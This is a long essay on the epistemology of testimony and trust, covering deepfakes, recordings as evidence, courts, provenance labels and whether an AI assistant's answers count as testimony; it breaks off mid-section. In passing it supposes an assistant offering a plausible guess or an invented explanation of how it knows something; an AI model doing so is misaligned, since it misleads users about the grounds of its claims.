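# Whom to believe when recordings cannot be verified: human contacts and AI advisors as trusted sources

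## Testimony, trust and why people depend on one another's word

Testimony, as philosophers use the word, is anything a person says or writes that is offered or taken as a reason to believe something. It includes evidence given in court, but also a neighbour's remark that the shop is shut, a doctor's diagnosis or a chapter of a history book. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about when a listener is justified in believing what another person says. Two recent changes have made this question more relevant. Software can now fabricate convincing photographs, audio and video, so a recording is weaker evidence than it used to be. And more than a billion people now ask AI systems questions, some of which they might once have asked a friend.

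Suppose a forty-second video goes round a town's group chats one afternoon. It shows a market warden shoving a fruit seller, who falls against his stall. By evening the council has said the video is fake, and the seller's family has accused the council of lying. Owen, who was at home, does not know what to think. His friend Ruth rings to tell him she was two stalls away. She says the warden did not shove the seller, and that the two men were tugging at a crate when the seller lost his grip. Owen then asks the AI assistant on his phone. It answers that the warden did push the seller, but only after the seller had pushed him, and that somebody probably trimmed the start of the video. Owen now has three accounts that cannot all be right, and he cannot go and look because the event is over.

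### Why nobody can check most of what they believe

Owen's position is less unusual than it seems. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) began by listing things he believed without having the evidence for them: that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car kept stalling because the carburettor needed rebuilding, and that nuclear power plants are not safe enough. He could imagine how to get the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them, because there is too much to gather in one lifetime and a good deal of it means nothing to anyone without years of training.

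Hardwig argues that such beliefs are better than guesses because person B can have good reasons to think that person A has good reasons for believing some proposition, p. B's evidence is about A, namely that A carried out the inquiry p requires and knows what she is talking about. Hardwig denies that this is evidence for p itself, because the case for p gets no stronger when B finds out that A has made it. When a belief passes through a chain of people, at least one of them must have carried out the inquiry.

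A need not be an expert. One of Hardwig's examples is a service station attendant who checks the oil and reports that it is fine. Ruth is in much the same position, since she only had to stand two stalls away and watch to learn what happened at the market. Owen's evidence is about Ruth. He knows that she goes to the market on Saturdays, has good eyesight and does not usually make things up.

People depend even more deeply on the word of experts. A layperson may be unable to carry out the expert's inquiry, judge the evidence or even understand it, but Hardwig holds that the layperson can still believe rationally. He argues that requiring people to have the evidence themselves would lead to an absurd result. In any complex culture more is known than one person could learn, so people would become less rational as that knowledge grew.

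Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics paper on charmed particles, which had 99 authors. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. Five groups then went through more than two million photographs to find 47 events. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. So either a person can know something without possessing the evidence for it, or the physicists know it only as a group. Hardwig leaves that choice to the reader. He concedes that a philosopher could avoid it by denying that work of this kind yields knowledge at all, but that gives up a lot to preserve the idea that people must each possess the evidence for what they know.

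Owen could check his sources by ringing another friend and asking whether Ruth is a careful observer, but then he would be taking that friend's word. Hardwig makes the same point about people who rank experts by asking other experts, which he says extends and refines their dependence without ending it. A layperson can still look for signs that a source is biased, lying, covering for colleagues or giving way to social pressure. Hardwig thinks these personal considerations matter more for laypeople than among experts, because experts can test one another's arguments directly and laypeople mostly cannot. Where experts disagree, he thinks a layperson can only suspend belief or settle the question on some admittedly nonrational basis.

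### Does a listener need reasons to believe a speaker?

Hardwig shows that people have to take one another's word, but he says less about what entitles them to do so. Few philosophers doubt that testimony gives knowledge. According to Gelfert's *Testimony* (2018), philosophers disagree about how and when it does.

David Hume, in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), gave testimony no special standing as evidence. He argued that people believe witnesses because they have observed that witnesses' reports usually match the facts. They would have no confidence in anyone's word if experience had not taught them that human beings have tolerable memories, some inclination to tell the truth and a sense of shame at being caught in a lie. To decide how strongly to believe a report, Hume held, a person should weigh the favourable instances against the contrary ones and subtract the smaller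 number from the greater. Listeners should hesitate when witnesses contradict each other, are few or of doubtful character, stand to gain, or speak either haltingly or too vehemently.

Hume's successors are called reductionists because they hold that the justification testimony provides reduces to perception, memory and inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* states their principle that a hearer may believe a speaker if and only if the hearer (a) has positive reasons, not themselves based on testimony, to think the testimony reliable, and (b) has no "undefeated defeater", meaning a reason for doubt that remains once everything else is taken into account.

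Global reductionists say that the hearer's positive reasons must support the reliability of testimony in general. C. A. J. Coady, whose 1992 book is the standard attack on this view, argued that nobody could have such reasons. To confirm what Alice says, a person will usually have to ask Bill, and to confirm that Bill is honest, ask Carly, and so on until the chain either circles back to Alice or never ends. Checking the facts in person would avoid this problem, but no one has time to confirm a fair sample of what they have heard about history, medicine and biology. Elizabeth Fricker, herself a reductionist, added that there is little use in measuring the reliability of testimony in general, since people are very reliable about which music they like and much less reliable about politics.

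Local reductionists such as Fricker ask only for a reason to think that this speaker is reliable on this occasion. Friends often meet that requirement. Someone who has often heard a friend announce a new pet, and then seen the animal, has a track record to reason from and needs no third party to vouch for the friend. The view has more trouble with three-year-olds, who surely learn from their parents but have no track record to judge them by. Similarly, a traveller in a new country seems entitled to believe a passer-by's directions to the hotel while knowing next to nothing about that person. Some philosophers also cite findings in social psychology that people are bad at telling when a particular statement is false, which would leave most listeners with weaker reasons than they suppose. Others interpret the psychology differently, and the dispute is still open.

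Anti-reductionists, by contrast, treat belief as the default. Thomas Reid argued against Hume in 1764 that if people's readiness to believe others came from experience, it would grow as they gained experience. Instead, it is greatest in small children, who have hardly any experience, and shrinks as they encounter lies. Reid concluded that nature gives people two matching dispositions, one to speak the truth and one to believe what others say. *Reid on Testimony and Perception* (1985) describes the analogy he went on to draw between testimony and perception. People trust their eyes unless they have a reason not to, without first proving them reliable, and Reid thought they should treat testimony the same way, though both sometimes fail.

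The argument from children is less decisive than it looks, because it concerns where credulity comes from. A reductionist can agree that children are born trusting and still hold that adults ought to have reasons for trusting others. The case against reductionism therefore depends mainly on the analogy with the senses, which holds only to the extent that speakers are disposed to tell the truth.

The modern anti-reductionist principle, which Coady and many others defend, drops the reductionist requirement that a hearer have positive reasons to believe a speaker. The hearer may believe the speaker as long as there is no undefeated defeater, meaning a reason for doubt that has not itself been answered. Critics reply that this licenses gullibility. A reader may have no particular reason to doubt an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website, but it would be careless to believe the blogger on that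 basis alone. In an example from Jennifer Lackey, aliens drop a notebook, written in what appears to be English, which records that tigers have eaten some of their friends. The finder has no reason either to believe or to doubt the report. Some anti-reductionists respond by requiring the hearer to stay alert for defeaters. Others have moved to hybrid views, on which, for example, adults need positive reasons but young children do not, or the hearer needs only modest reasons if the speaker is in fact reliable.

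On the reductionist view, Owen has to ask what he knows about Ruth's reliability on the kind of event she is reporting. She may have been right for twenty years about films, train times and mutual friends without Owen ever having had a chance to test her on a scuffle that lasted a few seconds. He also has to consider the factors on Hume's list: she is only one witness, another source contradicts her, and she may not be impartial if she buys her fruit at that stall every week.

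On the anti-reductionist view, Owen could believe Ruth on her word alone if he had heard nothing else. But he has seen the video, which looks like a defeater for her account. The council's statement that the video is fake may defeat that defeater, but the council employs the warden and has an obvious interest in saying so. By this point the presumption in Ruth's favour is of little further use, and Owen is weighing sources just as a reductionist would. The two theories differ more clearly over a stranger's comment under the video ("I was there, he pushed him"). If nothing else counted against the comment, an anti-reductionist would start by believing it, while a reductionist would start with no reason to.

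The assistant's answer fits the reductionist scheme more easily. Owen can ask how often the assistant has been right about local events, as he might with a weather forecast. Reid's presumption rests on the natural dispositions of human speakers and may not extend to a machine, depending on whether the machine's output is testimony. A verifiable video would spare Owen much of this reasoning, which is why the philosopher Regina Rini describes recordings as an "epistemic backstop" for testimony.

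### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

So far the question has been what Owen may believe, which is separate from whether he trusts Ruth or the assistant or merely relies on them. Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), drew the distinction that most later work starts from. Relying on someone means counting on them to behave in a certain way, for whatever reason, while trusting them means counting on their good will. People who trust "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". Kant's neighbours, who are supposed to have set their clocks by his daily habits, only relied on him. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because he had never undertaken anything on their behalf.

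Philosophers often shorten this to the slogan that trust, unlike reliance, can be betrayed. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* objects that the slogan omits half of what Baier wrote, because a breach of trust can let someone down without betraying them. If a van blocked Ruth's view and she claimed to have seen more than she did, she let Owen down, whereas lying to him to protect the seller would be a betrayal.

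People can keep relying on someone after they stop trusting them. Baier's example is a local shop where someone has poisoned the food on the shelves. Customers with nowhere else to go keep buying there, but they now count on the new security guard and the shopkeeper's concern for his profits. They may also still trust the shopkeeper to want them unharmed, so people can rely on someone and trust them at the same time. Owen might rely on his assistant in the way the customers rely on the shopkeeper's concern for profits, because the company that makes it would lose business if its answers were usually wrong. It is harder to say whether anything about the assistant could support more than this kind of reliance.

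Baier also treats trust as a three-part relation, in which A trusts B with some valued thing, C. A babysitter who repaints the nursery purple has acted untrustworthily, even if she meant well, because nobody entrusted her with the décor. Similarly, Owen may trust Ruth to give him an honest account of a fight but not trust her to diagnose his cough. The question "Do you trust AI?" is incomplete because it leaves out what the AI is being trusted with.

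Trustworthiness consists of whatever properties of a source make trust in it well placed. A source can have these properties without being trusted, and a confidence trickster can be trusted without having them. Theories differ on what the properties are, but Baier holds that reasonable trust requires good grounds for confidence in the other's good will, "or at least" the absence of good grounds for expecting ill will or indifference. The first standard is stricter and resembles the reductionist's demand for positive reasons, while the second resembles the anti-reductionist's default, so their dispute about belief also applies to trust.

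### What an AI advisor is in late 2026

An AI advisor is a conversational AI system that people consult for information, judgement or personal advice. The best known is OpenAI's ChatGPT. These systems use a language model, a program that engineers train on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to give answers that people find useful. Some answers come entirely from what the model learned in training, and the model has no record of which documents lie behind a given sentence. For other questions, the system searches the web and writes its answer from the pages it finds. According to *OpenAI称ChatGPT搜索查询量已达谷歌20%* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI's count of searches includes only queries that trigger a web search, not requests to define a term or explain a simple procedure.

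The system may also draw on what it has stored about the user. OpenAI's newer assistants, called dots, go further. *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, December 2026) describes them as proactive assistants that learn what matters to the user, work across the user's apps and offer help before anyone asks. For example, a dot might detect that an internet bill has gone up and look for a better deal. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that dots compete with Meta's assistant Muse.

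In the market example, the assistant's model finished training months ago and contains nothing about last Saturday. The assistant's account must therefore come from pages it has just found, which may include the posts Owen has been reading, or from a plausible guess. If it keeps a memory of its user, it may also have a note that Owen dislikes the council.

Use of these systems has spread fast. OpenAI passed a billion active users in July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). By early November, Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT as a consumer product, put the figure at 1.2 billion. Schwartz (2026), in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*, quotes him as saying that ChatGPT now handles about a fifth as many search-like queries as Google, though OpenAI has not said where its figure for Google comes from. ChatGPT has more than 100 million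 paid subscriptions, including business seats, or roughly one for every twelve weekly users, according to Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*. All these numbers come from the company, and they measure use, so they count someone who asks for a pancake recipe the same as someone who asks whether to leave a marriage.

### Will they, and should they?

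Most people have a small circle of sources whose word they accept on important matters without much checking, and Ruth is in Owen's. We can ask whether AI advisors will join her there and whether they should. The first question calls for a prediction, and the evidence for it comes from surveys, studies of social networks and experiments on how people take advice. The second is the normative question of whether an advisor's word deserves that acceptance, which depends on how reliable the advisor is, whether its errors are independent of everyone else's, and what it would take for it to be trustworthy.

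People may come to accept an advisor's word because it is always available and pleasant to talk to, even where its answers are poor. They may also refuse to listen to an advisor that is right more often than their friends are. A rise in the number of users is therefore not evidence that they are right to believe what they read, nor does a high score on an accuracy test show that anyone will believe the advisor.

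## What recordings do for testimony and what is lost when they cannot be verified

People have long settled disputes like the one over the market by replaying a recording to see who was wrong. The oldest known sound recording dates from 1857 and the oldest surviving film from 1888, so everyone now alive, at least in the richer countries, grew up with recordings to check.

### The epistemic backstop

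Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, argues that recordings also give people a reason to tell the truth when nobody ends up checking. She thinks that deepfakes, meaning video or sound recordings that someone has fabricated with machine learning, put this at risk. Her argument goes roughly as follows:

1. People can reasonably believe one another largely because speakers who lie, or who talk about things they know nothing about, risk their reputations.
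2. Recordings increase that risk. Listeners can check a speaker's story against a recording, and speakers know this before they open their mouths.
3. Recordings have this effect only because people treat them as better evidence than testimony.
4. Once convincing fakes are common, people will stop treating recordings as better evidence than testimony.
5. Speakers will then have less to fear from saying false things, and listeners will have less reason to believe them.

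Rini calls it "acute correction" when a recording exposes false testimony. In 1974 Richard Nixon spent months denying that he had known about the Watergate cover-up, and his aides publicly repeated the denial. Then he handed over a tape from June 1972 on which he ordered the CIA to interfere in the FBI's inquiry, and within weeks he resigned. In 2018 a reporter accused Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's finance ministry, of sexually harassing her during an interview. Fukuda denied it. When she released a recording, he said he could not tell whether the voice was his because he only ever heard it through his own body, but he soon had to resign.

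Rini thinks the other effect, which she calls "passive regulation", matters more. People who know that a camera may have caught an event have a reason to describe it accurately. After Donald Trump fired the FBI director James Comey in 2017, Comey alleged that Trump was retaliating against him over the Russia investigation. Trump tweeted that Comey had "better hope" there were no tapes of their conversations. No tapes ever appeared, and many observers took this as support for Comey, who knew about Nixon and had good reason to expect that a recording might surface.

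This part of the argument has the least evidence. Rini suspects that people give false testimony much less often than they did before recording became widespread, but she cites no measurements, and it is hard to see how anyone could get them now for the early nineteenth century. The Comey episode suggests only that observers expect the threat of a tape to keep people honest.

The threat must also matter more for some speakers than others. Ruth would have reasons to be honest with Owen even without cameras, since she will see him next week and he would mind if she lied. A stranger commenting under the video has no such reasons. Rini accepts that the backstop mainly supports testimony about public events, such as a scuffle in a market, because few people expect to be recorded at home.

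Rini uses a painting to explain why a recording should outrank a witness. She had visited the temple of Concordia at Agrigento in Sicily, and Leo von Klenze's picture of it in a Berlin gallery looked wrong to her. A photograph later showed her that nobody could see the temple and the city from the angle Klenze had painted. He had rearranged the scene to improve the composition. Someone who learns from a painting depends on the painter's skill and honesty, much as a listener depends on a speaker's. A photograph seems different because it can show things that the photographer never noticed. Some philosophers conclude that a photograph gives its viewer perceptual evidence, closer to looking through a window than to hearing a report.

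Rini expects people to stop treating recordings this way after a series of "backstop crises", public rows in which someone plausibly dismisses a damaging recording as a fake. She asks readers to imagine Nixon claiming that his enemies had synthesised his voice, which would have sounded absurd in 1974. Trust can erode even if no fake fools anyone, or no fake exists, because people who see one recording reasonably challenged start to wonder about the next. Eventually they will treat a recording like a painting, as only as reliable as the person who made it.

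However, people have known for decades that photographs can mislead, and nothing so dramatic has happened. In 1920 Arthur Conan Doyle vouched for photographs of fairies that two girls in Yorkshire had made with cardboard cut-outs. Rini replies that people have so far been able to check photographs against video. In 2019, when an odd picture seemed to show Joe Biden nibbling his wife's finger at a rally, a journalist looked for the video. If people can no longer rely on video either, they have nothing further to check.

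Rini adds that machine learning lets a faker answer a challenge quickly, a reply that is stronger now than when she made it. In 2016 Trump's campaign denied that its manager, Corey Lewandowski, had grabbed a reporter, and said that no camera had caught it. Journalists then found two videos that showed him doing it from different angles. The videos were convincing because nobody could have faked a matching pair overnight.

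### How much a video tells its viewer

The philosopher Don Fallis has a simpler account, which does not depend on whether cameras make people more honest. According to Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), his view is that people could learn a lot from video because faking it took so much time and money, and that they will learn less from it once faking is quick and cheap. In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, Fallis borrows a definition of information from Brian Skyrms's work on signals. A signal R carries the information that S if R is more likely to occur when S is true than when S is false. The bigger the difference, the more information R carries.

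Deepfakes shrink the difference by making false positives more likely. Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky (2026) point out in *Deepest Fakes* that better technology does this in two ways, by making each fake harder to spot and by exposing viewers to more fakes.

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives a way to put numbers on this. In its simplest form:

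odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting the evidence if the event happened, divided by the probability of getting it if the event did not happen.

Suppose Owen initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the warden shoved the seller, which is odds of 1 to 9. If the warden did shove him, there is a 50% chance that a video like this one would reach Owen. If he did not, the video would have to be fake, and the chance of such a fake reaching Owen is only 0.1%. The likelihood ratio is 500, so the odds become 500 to 9. After watching the video, Owen should be about 98% confident that the shove happened.

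Now suppose that fakes are easy to make, and that a video like this would turn up 10% of the time even if there had been no shove. The ratio falls to 5 and the odds fall to 5 to 9, a probability of about 36%. Owen should still think there was probably no shove, even though the video may be genuine and may be the same file in both cases.

These numbers are made up, and the likelihood ratio depends on the motive for faking a video as well as the cost. If nobody has a reason to fake a video of a market warden, a fake is unlikely even when the software is free, but somebody might make one if the council is in a bitter dispute over stall rents.

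Ruth's report also makes more difference now, because the evidence against it is much weaker, though she is no more reliable than before. Suppose she has not seen the video and is four times as likely to say there was no shove when there was none as when there was one. When the video has a ratio of 500, her report lowers Owen's confidence in the shove from 98% to 93%, so he still believes what he saw. When the video has a ratio of 5, her report lowers his confidence from 36% to 12%, which is almost where he started.

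On Fallis's account, only the video's ratio has to fall. Rini would add that the ratio for witnesses will also fall, because they have less to fear from contradiction, though it should fall further for strangers than for Ruth.

Fakes can also deprive Owen of knowledge even when his belief is true. Harris (2024), in *AI or Your Lying Eyes*, separates the danger of believing a fake from the danger of rejecting a genuine video, then adds a third possibility, that a viewer believes a genuine video but was merely lucky not to have met a fake. Philosophers compare this viewer with a driver who looks at the only real barn in a district full of barn façades. The driver correctly believes it is a barn, but many would hesitate to call that knowledge. Matthews (2023), in *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos*, argues that the possibility of sophisticated fakes can weaken a viewer's justification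 even for believing authentic footage. Harris had already examined several ways this might happen in *Real Fakes*. Whether Owen strictly "knows" matters less here than how confident he should be, and the likelihood ratio is enough to settle that.

### Was there ever a golden age?

Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, thinks Rini misdescribes how people learned from recordings. On Rini's account, someone who watches a genuine video relies on nobody else. Habgood-Coote, drawing on the philosophers Dominic Lopes and Sanford Goldberg, argues that viewers have always relied on many people. Someone who reads a thermometer takes nobody's word for the temperature, but still depends on the people who designed, made and maintained the thermometer. Similarly, someone who believes a news photograph depends on a profession that punishes its members for doctoring pictures.

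On this view, passing off a deepfake as a real video breaks the norms of a social practice, and people were breaking those norms long before deep learning. Nineteenth-century photographers pasted one picture's sky onto another picture's landscape. In 1869, around the time of William Mumler's trial over his "spirit photographs" of dead relatives, a New York newspaper asked who could trust a photograph from then on. After the fall of the Paris Commune in 1871, Eugène Appert posed actors as communards committing atrocities, pasted the real communards' heads onto the actors' bodies and sold the results as prints and postcards. During the Spanish-American War of 1898, film-makers staged naval battles with toy boats. That year, the editor of a photography magazine wrote that "everybody 'fakes'".

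Habgood-Coote uses this history to pose a dilemma for the pessimists. If deepfakes are bad enough to stop people learning anything from video, then earlier fakery should have stopped people learning anything from photographs, which few pessimists want to claim. Instead, journalists began in the 1890s to treat "fake" as an insult rather than a neutral name for a technique, and news photographers built a professional identity around not faking. He concludes that deepfakes bring a quantitative decline in the reliability of a practice that was already flawed.

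This is a fair correction to the idea that cameras once gave everyone a clear view of the world, but it is less reassuring than it sounds. A merely quantitative change can still be large, as a fall from 98% to 36% is. The recovery that Habgood-Coote describes took decades, and one New York paper was still printing staged and composite pictures in the 1920s and 1930s. The norms that eventually worked governed professionals who could lose their jobs, while whoever put the market video in a group chat probably has no job at stake.

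Part of Habgood-Coote's case is also out of date. He called most deepfakes "superbly janky", and in 2022 he had good examples, such as a fake Volodymyr Zelensky whose head sat off-centre on his neck. People can no longer count on deepfakes having such flaws.

Habgood-Coote makes a more plausible suggestion in a footnote. Rini treats recordings as the standard against which people check testimony, but Habgood-Coote wonders whether people have instead been checking all their sources against one another, with none more basic than the rest. If so, people could lose recordings as an independent check and still be able to check much of what they are told. How much they could check would depend on how good their other sources were and whether those sources made different mistakes.

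### Judging a video by where it came from

Harris, too, thinks predictions of catastrophe are overblown. In *Video on Demand* (2021), which Diamantis and colleagues discuss at length, he observes that a video's value as evidence depends on both what it shows and who supplies it. People can keep believing footage from sources they trust and be sceptical about the rest.

The market example shows why this helps. The ratio of 5 was for a video that turns up in a group chat. Suppose the local newspaper had published the video instead. If the chance of its publishing such a video was still 50% after a real shove but only 0.5% without one, the ratio would be 100, and Owen should be about 92% confident. Even when fakes are easy to make, he can give more weight to a video from a more reliable source.

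A faker can add the newspaper's logo or generate a familiar newsreader to introduce the clip. Harris suggests going directly to the source, such as the newspaper's own site. That works for Owen. The newspaper can trust what its own photographers shoot, but Harris's suggestion doesn't help it decide what to do with clips that readers send in.

Habgood-Coote notes that, from Rini's point of view, this reply concedes her point. If Owen believes the video because he trusts the newspaper, he is in effect taking the newspaper's word for it, so the recording has been demoted to the standing of testimony, as she predicted. The remaining disagreement is about how well testimony can work without a backstop.

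Rini also points out that phone videos of police violence against Black people in the United States have let witnesses prove things that much of the public would not have accepted on their word. If a video is only as credible as the person who filmed it, the people others already disbelieve have the most to lose.

### How courts handle evidence that anyone can fake

Diamantis and colleagues, two law professors and a philosopher, start from the worst case, "deepest fakes", which cost nothing to make and which nobody can tell from authentic recordings by examining the content. They think courts can cope even with these, because courts have always heard witnesses, who can lie easily and whose good lies sound the same as the truth.

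For centuries courts tried to spare jurors from deciding who was lying. In a medieval ordeal, the accused might carry a hot iron for nine paces, and three days later the court would inspect the burns for God's verdict. The Church withdrew its support for ordeals in 1215. Later rules barred many likely liars from testifying, including criminal defendants and both parties to a civil dispute. Legislatures on both sides of the Atlantic began to abolish those rules in the 1840s, and almost anyone can now testify before a jury.

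Jurors are no better than other people at detecting lies. In experiments, people tell lies from truths about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. According to Diamantis and colleagues, other witnesses, documents, motives and, above all, cross-examination make the system workable.

Courts fitted photographs into the same system. In 1881 New York's highest court compared a photograph to a painted portrait. Jurors could consider it if other testimony supported the likeness, and they remained free to doubt it. Courts now also accept some recordings as "silent witnesses", even when no person observed the event. When robbers locked a bank's tellers in the vault, for example, a court accepted photographs from the bank's camera because other witnesses could explain how the camera worked and who had handled the film.

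The article's main example is a car crash. A woman filming her dog doing a trick happens to catch the crash and a green traffic light in the background. In court she says that she used her phone's default settings, and she produces the phone with the file still on it. She could have generated the whole scene from a sentence of text, but she has no connection with either driver and so no apparent reason to. In Bayesian terms, this lack of motive keeps the probability that the video is fake low.

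American judges already reason this way. Appeals courts in Illinois in 2020 and Virginia in 2023 refused to discount recordings merely because deepfakes exist. Fakes have also reached court, as in a British custody case where a mother used doctored audio to make the father sound dangerous. Diamantis and colleagues searched American cases in September 2024 and found none in which a court had identified a deepfake in evidence. They suspect that courts were failing to catch deepfakes.

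Their argument is persuasive about courts, though the dog video is an easy case and a video filmed by one of the drivers would be harder. It is less clear how much the argument helps Owen, because nobody in the group chat has sworn an oath, and he cannot cross-examine the person who posted the clip or ask to see the phone. Diamantis and colleagues still expect ordinary people to adapt, just as they learned to discount anonymous claims on the internet.

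They may be right, but they worry too little about people becoming too skeptical. They write that if jurors come to doubt all recordings, this is "the system working as intended". Someone with a true recording and nobody respectable to vouch for it would disagree.

### Who can still spot a fake?

People mostly cannot tell whether a video is fake by looking at it. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of the research, cites a 2021 experiment in which Nils Köbis and colleagues found that people did no better than chance at telling deepfakes from real videos and overestimated their own ability. Deepfakes have improved since then. Chatbots miss fake videos too, so asking one is not a dependable check. Diamantis and colleagues write that even experts are having trouble, although the survey they cite for this is from 2022.

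Forensic experts look for traces that software leaves in fake videos, such as unnatural blinking or a pulse that does not match across the face. But fakers can read the same research, and they found a way around the blinking test soon after researchers published it. Hany Farid, a prominent digital forensics specialist, warned in 2018 that people could also use detection tools to train a generator until its output evades them.

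Automated detectors also raise false alarms, and Harris thinks this problem could be severe because genuine videos greatly outnumber fakes. Suppose a website hosts a million videos, 1,000 of them fake, and its detector is right 99% of the time about both kinds. It will flag 990 fakes and 9,990 genuine videos, so about ten in every eleven flagged videos will be genuine. The fakes it misses may also gain credibility. Harris cites work by Gordon Pennycook and colleagues, which found that labelling some misinformation as false makes unlabelled misinformation on the same platform more believable.

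### The liar's dividend

After the fake Zelensky video of 2022, which fooled hardly anyone, Farid worried more about whether people would believe the next real one. He said some viewers might now see the president on television and think, "is this real?" Experiments suggest he was right to worry about doubt as well as deception. When Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed people a deepfake of Barack Obama, it was more likely to make them uncertain than to mislead them.

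The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage this doubt gives dishonest people, who can dismiss a true recording as a fake. People can also sincerely doubt a genuine recording. In late 2018 Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, appeared in a video after a stroke had kept him out of sight for months. Some opponents believed that he was dead and that the army had faked the footage. Rini reports that the video now seems to have been real, but that the accusation contributed to a failed coup.

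Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and colleagues ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults for *The Liar's Dividend* (2024). Participants learned of real political scandals and then of a response in which the politician called the story misinformation. These responses won back some support when participants had read about the scandal, but mostly failed when they had seen a video of it. This counts against the idea that public trust in video had already collapsed, but the experiments predate current video software, and the result might be different today.

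Warnings can add to the problem. Harris cites a 2021 study by John Ternovski and colleagues, who found that warning people about deepfakes made them less willing to believe even genuine videos. A public campaign that teaches suspicion may therefore help liars, unless it also teaches people which videos to suspect.

Owen can learn very little from the council's denial, since the council would probably have called the video fake whether or not its warden had shoved anyone. If the council is lying, it benefits because the video no longer proves much.

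### What a provenance label proves

Engineers can try to certify genuine recordings instead of looking for fakes. Some cameras and phones now sign each file with a secret cryptographic key and attach the resulting provenance label to the file. Anyone can then check the signature. If it is valid, the file came from a device or program that held the key, and nobody has altered the signed material since.

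That is useful, but it doesn't prove that the event took place. Diamantis and colleagues describe how someone can cheat simply by playing a fake on a screen and filming it with a device that signs its recordings. People can also feed a phone a false location, and in 2018 researchers showed how to alter footage stored on police body cameras. A missing label proves even less, because many genuine recordings have none.

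If the market video did carry a valid label from somebody's phone, with Saturday's date, it would be much less likely that someone had invented the whole scene. Owen still wouldn't know what happened before the person started filming. The same problem arose with Abraham Zapruder's authentic film of the Kennedy assassination. On one theory that Rini mentions, the first shot came before Zapruder turned his camera on, and investigators went wrong because they assumed the film covered the whole shooting.

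Owen would still have to ask who filmed the scuffle, why they started when they did, and who else saw it. As recordings lose value as evidence, the answers to these questions matter more, and so does the word of whoever supplies them. But this raises the relative weight of every other source, including the bad ones, so it gives Owen no reason to prefer a friend to a newspaper, or either to the assistant on his phone.

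## Whether an AI's answer is testimony

Owen's AI assistant answered that the warden pushed the seller, but only after the seller had pushed the warden. If a woman at the bus stop had said the same thing, her remark would have been testimony. Philosophers disagree about whether the assistant's answer is testimony too.

Most theories of testimony exclude machines from the start. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, traces this to three assumptions: that testifiers have intentions, that others can judge them as rational and responsible, and that people can trust them rather than merely rely on them. Other critics add that listeners must be able to question a testifier. Leaving trust aside for now, the case against AI testimony goes roughly as follows:

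1. Someone testifies only if they intend to communicate something.
2. Someone testifies only if listeners can challenge them about it.
3. Someone testifies only if they take responsibility for its being true.
4. An AI system has no intentions, cannot meet a challenge and cannot take responsibility.
5. Therefore an AI system's answers are not testimony.

The argument succeeds if even one of these three conditions is necessary for testimony and AI systems fail it. Anyone who wants to call the assistant's answer testimony therefore has to show, for each condition, that it is unnecessary or that AI systems meet it.

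### Did anyone mean it?

Diaries are a problem for the premise about intention. Sylvia Plath may not have meant her diaries to inform strangers, but people who read them after her death learned about her life. Jennifer Lackey's definition of testimony allows for this. An act of communication can be testimony either because the speaker reasonably intends it to convey some information or because the audience reasonably takes it to do so. Owen reasonably takes the assistant's sentence to convey that the seller pushed first, so the sentence seems to count as testimony. Lackey excludes it by adding that only persons testify, since only they have intentions, desires and motives.

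It isn't clear that she is entitled to add this. Freiman and Miller (2020), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, report an objection from the philosopher Billy Wheeler. Lackey thinks a creationist teacher can testify that evolution happened without believing it. Wheeler asks why a machine can't testify if testifiers need neither believe what they say nor intend to inform anyone.

A critic could rely on a weaker premise, that somebody must at least have meant the words. Plath meant hers, whoever she expected to read them. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that AI systems do not meet even this condition, because words need certain intentions behind them to have a literal meaning and language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. In *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, Tiehen argues that language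 models cannot understand causes and therefore cannot understand minds, which prevents them from performing speech acts such as asserting or promising. The claim about causes is harder to defend now that models routinely write programs, run them, read the error messages and fix the faults.

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, take the opposite view, that systems like ChatGPT have beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions in the full sense. They accuse their opponents of a "Just an X" fallacy, which is to reason that a system cannot think because it is just a program for predicting words. By the same reasoning, Ruth could not think, because her brain is just a lot of cells. Cappelen and Dever start from what the systems visibly do, such as answering questions, and infer the mental states that usually go with it. But a critic will object that this assumes the systems really answer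 questions, when they may only produce sentences that would be answers if a person said them.

Nobody has settled this, and the premise about intention is therefore a weak place to rest the case against AI testimony.

### Asking a follow-up question

A 2025 forum essay, *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, relies more on the premise about challenge. It argues that readers care about the thinking behind words as well as the words. People who assert something stake some of their reputation on it, and listeners roughly track who has been right about what. Listeners can also ask a speaker what she meant, what she considered and rejected, and how sure she is. The essay argues that readers of AI text have no one to ask these questions because no one's thinking lies behind it.

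Owen can ask his assistant as many follow-up questions as he likes, but it can't search its memory of the event, as Ruth can try to do when he asks her how she could see past the crate. If he asks the assistant how it knows that the seller pushed first, it can search again or produce a plausible explanation. At best it will point him to somebody's post, and then he has to question whoever wrote it.

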